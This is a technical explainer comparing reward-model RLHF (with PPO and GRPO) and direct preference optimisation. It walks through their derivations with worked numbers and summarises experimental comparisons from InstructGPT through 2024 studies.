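# Direct preference optimisation and reward-model RLHF: how they compare, how each fails, and why researchers turned to more detailed feedback

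## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback with a reward model work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, trains the language model on the same comparisons in a single stage, without a separate reward model. Developers have used one method or the other to train most of the well-known chat models since ChatGPT. Both methods start from limited information, because the rater records only that answer A is better than answer B, not how much better it is or why.

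Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows a model's initial training on web text into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Most new ideas now come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but preference training is still the tool for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or whether an explanation helps the person who asked.

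### Origins

The method comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write down a reward function. They showed raters pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers and trained the agent to maximise the model's score. A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. The main attraction was how little human feedback the method needed. These agents need an enormous amount of practice, but raters saw less than 1% of it because the reward model scored the rest.

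Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, extended the method to language by training models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter feedback-trained model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of their lead over the imitation-trained models at 6.7 billion parameters. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied nearly the same method to general requests from users. They named the result InstructGPT, and OpenAI later described ChatGPT's training as the same apart from slight differences in data collection.

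### A response as a probability, and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model gives the response a probability equal to their product, 0.18. This product becomes tiny for responses of realistic length (for 200 tokens at 0.8 each, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰), so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

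A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it is given. In Lambert's example, a model asked for the capital of France may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer instead. Developers collect prompts with good answers, often written by contractors, and train the model to raise the probability of each token in those answers. The loss is the same next-token loss used in pretraining, but computed only on the answer's tokens. A frozen copy of the resulting model then serves as the *reference model* for later training.

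Training only on demonstrations has drawbacks. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that the imitation loss treats inventing a fact the same as picking a different synonym, since both are tokens that depart from the demonstration. The loss also pushes the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones. And imitation data contain no bad answers marked as bad, so the model gets no direct evidence about what to avoid.

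### Why raters compare

Asking raters to compare answers has advantages over asking them to write an ideal answer or score each answer out of ten. Writing is slow, and it limits the data to what the rater can produce. Many people can recognise a good proof or a good backflip but could not produce either. Scoring is unreliable because people do not hold to a fixed scale. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

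A further experiment tested whether comparisons are better data when rater consistency isn't a factor. It used an artificial rater that supplied either true scores or comparisons derived from them. On the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to scores, probably because the size of the true reward varied so widely. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better. The case for comparisons therefore rests mostly on people finding them easier to make reliably, and it would weaken if raters could give richer judgements just as consistently.

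The resulting data consists of *binary preference pairs*, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. To collect pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore processed all the pairs from each ranking together. The labels are also noisy, and the labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

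### The reward model

A reward model has to turn these noisy choices into a score for any response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

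The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2.0 and B has 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that raters will choose A roughly four times in five. If the rewards are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other.

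The reward model itself is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response. Training adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

With the rewards above, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, if the rater chose A, and about 1.70 if the rater chose B. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the reward gap is 1 minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, so it is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further influence.

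The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same 0.82 and the same loss, so nothing in the data fixes the zero point. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the zero point can even differ from prompt to prompt. The training loss therefore gives no reason to think that an answer scoring 2.0 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 1.0 on another. To set a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The data does constrain the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward would turn the gap of 1.5 into 3.0 and the prediction into 0.95, which the data can contradict.

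The Bradley-Terry model implies that raters almost never err when one answer is far better. This is slightly wrong, because real raters misread and misclick at some steady rate however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Ouyang and colleagues and most later developers used the plain loss above, which does not allow for such errors.

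### What the second stage maximises

In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. The developers look for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts x from a dataset and responses y sampled from the policy, and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model finds unlikely. The constant β sets the exchange rate. Suppose a response scores 2.0 and has become 148 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5 and the response is worth 1.5.

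Without the reward term, the best policy would be the reference model, and training would accomplish nothing. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL term. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring way of answering, and it keeps responses similar to the text the reward model saw in training. Far from that text, the reward model's scores may be worthless, and pushing them higher can make the answers worse (overoptimisation). A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The arbitrary zero point of the rewards doesn't matter here, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the best policy.

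On paper this objective has an exact solution, which is the starting point of DPO. RLHF approaches it by trial and error instead.

### One step of PPO

The model receives a reward only after it has sampled a complete response, and sampling cannot be differentiated through. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem by making sampled tokens more probable when the reward is high and less probable when it is low. The standard method in early RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced for robot control and games.

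In each training step, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model gives each finished response a single score, which PPO credits to the final token. The KL penalty is subtracted from the reward at each token, based on how far the policy's probability for that token exceeds the reference model's.

A reward of 1.5 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so PPO trains another network, the value model, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, a token's *advantage* is the reward that followed minus this prediction. If the value model predicted 1.0 partway through a response and the reward that followed was 1.4, the advantage at that token is +0.4, and the update should make the token more likely. Implementations usually blend the predictions from several positions to reduce noise. Subtracting the prediction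 makes the update much steadier, and it adds no bias because the prediction depends only on the prompt and the text so far.

Finally the policy changes. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when it was sampled, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises with its probability up to 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so there is no further gain from raising it. If the advantage is negative, the gain from lowering the probability stops at 0.08. When the policy has moved a token in the wrong direction, the clip does not apply and the full correction goes through. The limit is soft, because updates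 made for other tokens can still carry this one past it.

The clip lets developers take several gradient steps on one batch of samples, which take a lot of compute to generate. Schulman and colleagues compared training with and without it on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With neither a clip nor a penalty, it was −0.39, worse than random, because the policy scored very badly on one task. The networks were tiny, and the tasks were very different from generating text, so these numbers do not carry over to language models, but oversized updates are a danger there too.

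The clip and the KL penalty compare the policy with different models. The clip limits how far the policy moves from the version that produced the current batch a few gradient steps earlier, and that version is replaced every round. The KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, which never changes. After the update, the new policy samples fresh responses and the cycle repeats. PPO is an *online* method because the reward model always scores responses from the current policy, whereas offline training uses a fixed set of responses.

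### GRPO: a group average for a value model

PPO in this form uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The value model requires a lot of compute, and according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) it is typically as large as the policy. It is also hard to train well, and Lambert notes that researchers have not settled how best to build one from a language model.

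Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the group's average takes the place of the value model's prediction:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.61, so the advantages are roughly +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whereas PPO's value model could distinguish a good opening from a bad ending. The clipped update stays the same, but the KL penalty usually moves from the reward to the loss as a separate term.

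A drawback of this simplification is that there is nothing to learn from a prompt if all the responses in its group score alike. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on replacing PPO's clip, lists group size, the diversity of rewards and the formula for the standard deviation among the factors that determine how informative the estimate is. In the example, dividing by three instead of four in that formula would cut the top advantage from 1.63 to 1.41. Dividing the rewards by the standard deviation is contentious. A group scoring 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.005 gets practically the same advantages as the group above, although its differences are a hundred times smaller and may be only reward-model noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for a similar reason. Lambert sees a drawback to dropping it, since when only one sample solves a hard problem, the model may need a strong push toward that sample.

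### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues ran the full pipeline, with PPO, on GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The team used roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO, which needs prompts but no further human labels. Most prompts came from users of OpenAI's API. The team trained every policy against a 6-billion-parameter reward model because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model proved unstable.

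Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. These figures reflect the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, since the original GPT-3 had neither. The effect of RLHF is clearer in the comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning, where labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time.

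Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the models had not merely learned the quirks of particular contractors. RLHF made the models worse at standard academic tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-token training on web text into the PPO updates, and labellers liked the answers just as much.

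## How does direct preference optimisation do without a reward model?

PPO and GRPO search for a good policy by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from the exact solution of the RLHF objective (reward minus a KL penalty). Nobody can compute this solution for a real language model, but it gives a formula linking every reward function to its best policy. The formula can be rearranged to give, for any policy, a reward function for which that policy is best. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the raters' choices, using the loss that would otherwise train a reward model.

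### The exact solution

For a single prompt x, the objective is to find the policy π that maximises

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

over responses y sampled from π. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) merges the two terms into one logarithm:

average of log(π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)])

This would be a KL divergence if the values in square brackets formed a probability distribution, but they don't generally add up to 1. Their sum over all possible responses is the normalising constant Z(x), and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

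π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. It gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work in reinforcement learning.

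Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With β = 1, the multipliers are e, e² and 1, or about 2.72, 7.39 and 1. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 1.36, 2.22 and 0.20, which sum to Z = 3.78. Dividing by Z gives the optimum in the table.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
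| Reward | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| β × log-ratio, β = 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| β × log-ratio, β = 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −1.50 |

B has the highest reward, but the best policy still gives A more than a third of the probability. Always answering B would give a reward of 2 minus a KL penalty of 1.20, for a net of 0.80. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives 1.10, and the best policy gives 1.33. Halving β squares the multipliers, which raises B's probability to 0.81 and reduces C's to almost zero.

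### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example with β = 1, log Z is 1.33. Adding it to the log-ratios −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33 gives the original rewards 1, 2 and 0.

For a language model, Z(x) is out of reach. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. The Bradley-Terry model removes the difficulty, because it predicts a rater's choice from the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

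P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)))

In the example, the log-ratios of B and A differ by 0.67 − (−0.33) = 1, which is also the difference between their rewards. Both routes therefore predict that raters will choose B over A with probability σ(1), or 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, the log-ratios differ by 2, and multiplying by β gives 1 again.

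The last step is to put the policy being trained, π, in the place of π* and make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)))

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with β log(π / π_ref) substituted for the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the *implicit reward*, and their paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The policy both generates responses and scores them, and each score measures how much the policy has raised or lowered the response's probability relative to the reference model.

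Rafailov and colleagues proved that, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function has exactly one policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. Such a constant changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so this form of reward is not too restrictive. This is also why the zero point of an ordinary reward model was arbitrary. DPO fixes the zero point, and in the example with β = 1 it does so by shifting the rewards 1, 2 and 0 down by 1.33.

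The proof concerns which rewards a policy can represent, but it doesn't guarantee that a limited set of pairs will pick out the right one. If raters only compare A with B, the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy could give C, the worst response, a probability of 0.90 and still have the same loss as the optimum if it divided the rest between A and B in the right proportion. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) constructed a counter-example of this kind in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*

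### What one update does

Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −118 under the policy and −120 under the reference model, and the rejected response has log-probabilities of −133 and −130, respectively. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a gap of 0.5. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is then σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47.

The gradient of the loss gives the direction of the update. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

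−β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

where ∇ log π(chosen) is the change in the network's parameters that raises the chosen response's log-probability fastest. Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. Only the gap between them has to grow, though, and in practice both probabilities often fall.

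The sigmoid in front weights the pair. As in reward-model training, it equals 1 minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, which is 0.38 in the example above. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. After that, the policy learns most from the pairs that its implicit reward still ranks wrongly.

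The reference model also affects the direction of the update only through this weight. Without it, training raises the log-probability of every chosen response and lowers that of every rejected one. Because a log-probability can fall without limit, training keeps lowering it long after the rejected response's probability has become negligible. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline of this kind, called unlikelihood training. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the model produced a few relevant words and then repeated "when" dozens of times.

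β also affects how far the policy moves from the reference model before the weight becomes small. The weight falls to 0.18 when the implicit reward gap reaches 1.5. With β = 0.1, that requires a log-ratio gap of 15, so the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must have grown about 3.3-million-fold since the start of training. If that change came entirely from the chosen response and were spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token would have become about 8% more probable. With β = 0.5, the same reward gap needs only a 20-fold change in the odds, so the weight falls sooner and the policy stays closer to the reference model.

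### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The sentiment task was the most controlled. GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone from their first few tokens. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the team could measure each method's performance exactly. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and had the classifier rank them, which gave six pairs per opening. They then trained 22 models with different methods and settings, recording the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO used the classifier itself as its reward, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain that gap. Both methods had the same objective, so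 the PPO runs must have optimised it poorly, and another team might tune PPO better.

The summarisation experiment used the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against human-written ones. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, where the choice is more random, PPO's summaries could drop to the level of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's held up much better. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

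When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked which one better covered the important points, a slight preference for PPO, and 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for conciseness. The team used the second prompt for its main results because it matched human judgements better, but DPO's lead is small if changing the judge's instructions can reverse it.

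The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence about PPO. The team trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two answers, one labelled as preferred. GPT-4 chose DPO's answers over the preferred answers in the test set more often than not. The only PPO model compared was a public one trained on the same dataset, and the team could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 answers to each question and returned the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better without generating 128 answers each time.

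These results showed that DPO works and that its simplicity need not lower quality at this scale. They did not settle whether DPO beats a well-tuned PPO, and the team barely tuned DPO's β either.

### What developers save and what they give up

With DPO, developers train neither a reward model nor a value model, although GRPO does without a value model too. They also avoid sampling during training, which is slow because a model generates text one token at a time. DPO instead uses existing responses, and the policy and the reference model can each compute the probability of an existing response in a single pass. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory.

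Lambert thinks DPO's greatest effect was to let many more people experiment with preference training. It took a few months to catch on, while researchers discovered that it needs unusually low learning rates. The chat model Zephyr-β made it popular in October 2023, and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B used DPO or a variant of it. DPO is still in use, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage after supervised fine-tuning that made the model's answers more helpful and preserved its reasoning. Plain DPO had lowered the model's benchmark accuracy until the developers switched off a mechanism that balances work between parts of the network.

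Developers who use DPO mainly give up feedback on the policy's new answers. A DPO dataset is fixed, so if the policy develops a bad habit that appears in none of the pairs, no label corrects it. In RLHF, the reward model scores whatever the policy currently produces. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade between real human judgements of old answers, which DPO uses, and a model's predictions of human judgements of new ones, which RLHF uses. Those predictions get less reliable as the policy moves away from the text on which the reward model trained, so RLHF doesn't have a clear advantage here.

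Standard DPO also cannot train on a prompt until someone has labelled a pair of responses to it, whereas PPO can use unlabelled prompts because the reward model scores the responses. In the summarisation experiment, PPO trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts and DPO did not, which makes DPO's result there more impressive.

Finally, DPO has no separate reward model to inspect. Developers can test a reward model on held-out comparisons, find that it favours long answers, for example, and fix it before it influences any policy. They can also reuse it to filter data or compare several policies. *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a 2023 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, asked whether keeping reward modelling separate from policy training matters for stability at scale, and reported that the leading laboratories did keep them separate. It also noted that a reward model can learn from new kinds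 of judgement while the reinforcement learning stays the same, whereas a new kind of label may require a new version of the DPO loss, with no guarantee that one exists.

### How good a scorer is the implicit reward?

A DPO-trained policy can still be used to score new answers, by computing its implicit reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward with ordinary reward models trained on the same data, using models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The two did equally well on held-out pairs from the training dataset. When the prompts or responses came from elsewhere, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

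A policy can score answers that it cannot write, which counts against the natural explanation that it has to learn to write good answers, a harder task than recognising them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a puzzle whose solution is easy to check but hard to find: a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than an ordinary reward model, but the policy could not produce a single valid route.

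Razin and colleagues' explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, and making one token more probable leaves less probability for the others. If training makes "Yes" more probable as the first word of an answer, it may make "Sure" less probable, although the two mean the same.

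To test this, the team wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained both kinds of scorer to prefer the ones that agreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models stayed perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training on only eight answers is an extreme case, but the pattern also appeared in milder form on a large chat dataset when the team paraphrased the answers or translated them into French and Spanish. When they moved from chat to maths and code, the implicit reward did as well as the ordinary reward model or better. Its weakness is therefore specific to rewording, but this seriously limits its use for scoring fresh samples, which often express familiar content in new words.

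### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

The DPO loss doesn't require old responses, so developers can get some feedback on fresh answers by generating new pairs during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the options by s, the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses.

- *Offline DPO* is the original method. All the responses exist before training starts, and s is infinite. The responses can come from an earlier version of the policy or from other models. For Instella-MoE, the chosen responses came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) followed the same principle, that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either.
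- *Semi-online DPO* refreshes the generating model every so often. Lanchantin and colleagues used values of s from 5 to 100. Between refreshes, separate machines can generate responses in parallel with training. In a coarser version, often called iterative DPO, the policy trains on a whole dataset before generating the next one.
- *Online DPO* samples every pair from the current policy, so s is 1.

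Semi-online and online DPO need the new pairs labelled, and human raters are too slow to do this at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model for ordinary requests, taking the highest-scoring response to each prompt as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. For maths problems, a program checked the final answers, and they paired a correct response with an incorrect one. They skipped problems where the responses were all correct or all wrong.

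Online DPO therefore usually brings back a reward model or another judge, along with the extra computation needed to sample responses. Developers still don't need a value model, and each update uses only two responses per prompt, which takes less memory than GRPO's larger groups. They can also use unlabelled prompts again.

The policy's own implicit reward can replace a separate judge for scoring new samples, though the resulting model is somewhat worse. Lin and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model, measuring how often an evaluator preferred its answers to GPT-4's. Offline DPO raised this win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two rounds of iterative DPO then raised it to 13.9% when a separate reward model scored the samples, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did. Ultra-DPO, from He and colleagues, also scores fresh samples with the implicit reward, but it keeps training on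 the human-labelled pairs at the same time to limit the damage when those scores are wrong.

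## Which method gives better models in controlled comparisons?

The experiments that introduced DPO did not establish whether it could beat a well-tuned PPO. Two large comparisons in 2024 put PPO ahead, by a wide margin on programming problems and usually by a smaller margin on other tasks. But they mostly compared PPO, which trains on fresh responses, with DPO trained on a fixed dataset. Later experiments also trained DPO on fresh responses, and most of the difference disappeared. Whether training is online (on fresh responses) or offline (on a fixed dataset) therefore seems to matter more than the choice of loss function. But in a comparison from November 2026, offline DPO did about as well as RLHF.

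### PPO against DPO in 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude, yet the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. Xu and colleagues asked whether academic researchers were getting worse results from PPO than it could produce, and compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming.

For dialogue, the team trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Rafailov and colleagues had also used. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Iterative DPO, which trained on the model's own responses with labels from a reward model, came closer, losing 36% of its comparisons with PPO and winning 28%. A separate reward model, used only for evaluation, ranked the methods in the same order, with average scores of 0.718 for PPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO, 0.611 for DPO and 0.532 for supervised fine-tuning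 alone.

The safety experiment used a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The team merged them into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. With Llama 2 7B, 99.5% of PPO's responses were safe, compared with 95.8% for DPO and 99.9% for iterative DPO. Relative to a model released by the dataset's creators, PPO scored +1.69 on helpfulness and DPO scored −2.86.

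That helpfulness gap is misleading because, to get DPO to 95.8% safe responses, the team had removed every pair in which both responses were safe, and those were the only pairs that rewarded helpfulness. With those pairs left in, DPO scored +2.46 on helpfulness, but only 80.8% of its responses were safe. PPO was still better on both measures (+4.47 and 99.6%) when it started from a model with the same extra fine-tuning on safe responses.

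The largest differences came from programming, where no reward model was involved. Xu and colleagues ran each program against test cases and gave PPO a reward of 10 if it passed them all and 0 otherwise. For DPO, they built pairs of correct and incorrect programs. These results therefore compare PPO with DPO when the feedback is almost perfectly accurate, which it isn't in RLHF. On the APPS benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama with supervised fine-tuning solved 3.9% of competition-level problems within five attempts. The figure was 3.7% after iterative DPO and 9.1% after PPO. At 7 billion parameters, however, PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning.

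On CodeContest, a harder benchmark, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that had done well on the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, supervised fine-tuning 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. Its zero reflects a failed training run, so it is weak evidence of how much the two methods differ when both work.

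PPO could fail badly too. Xu and colleagues identified three settings that mattered:

- *Advantage normalisation* rescales the advantages in each batch, so that the size of the updates stays steady.
- *Large batches* make each update less noisy. The baseline used 64 examples.
- *A moving reference model* slowly follows the policy, as a running average of its parameters, so the KL penalty does not hold the policy close to its starting point.

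On introductory APPS problems, PPO without these settings cut the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Adding them one at a time raised it to 38.1%, 42.3% and then 44.4%. On dialogue, the settings raised the evaluation score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and PPO beat DPO even without them. DPO's derivation assumes a fixed reference model, so the best PPO runs, which used a moving one, optimised a slightly different objective.

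Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, controlled the data more tightly. Both methods started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and used the same labelled pairs. DPO used the pairs to train the model directly, while PPO used a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on them, with prompts from the same dataset. The team made this comparison on five datasets of up to 60,908 pairs and tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories.

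PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. The mean difference was 0.7 points, which was statistically significant but small, and it varied by category:

| Category | PPO minus DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

Some of these averages depend heavily on a single dataset. Almost all of the safety gain comes from votes collected on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. Training on those votes made the model much less safe with either method, but the drop was smaller with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point. Most of the loss in truthfulness comes from the Nectar dataset, where PPO was 8 points behind. On UltraFeedback, the dataset that gave the best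 models, PPO was 2.2 points ahead on truthfulness. The gain in reasoning may be because PPO-trained models were far more likely to work through a problem step by step without being asked.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, and its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Without preference training it scored 56.8, so some datasets made the model worse. The highest average came from training on UltraFeedback, in which a language model had scored several aspects of each answer.

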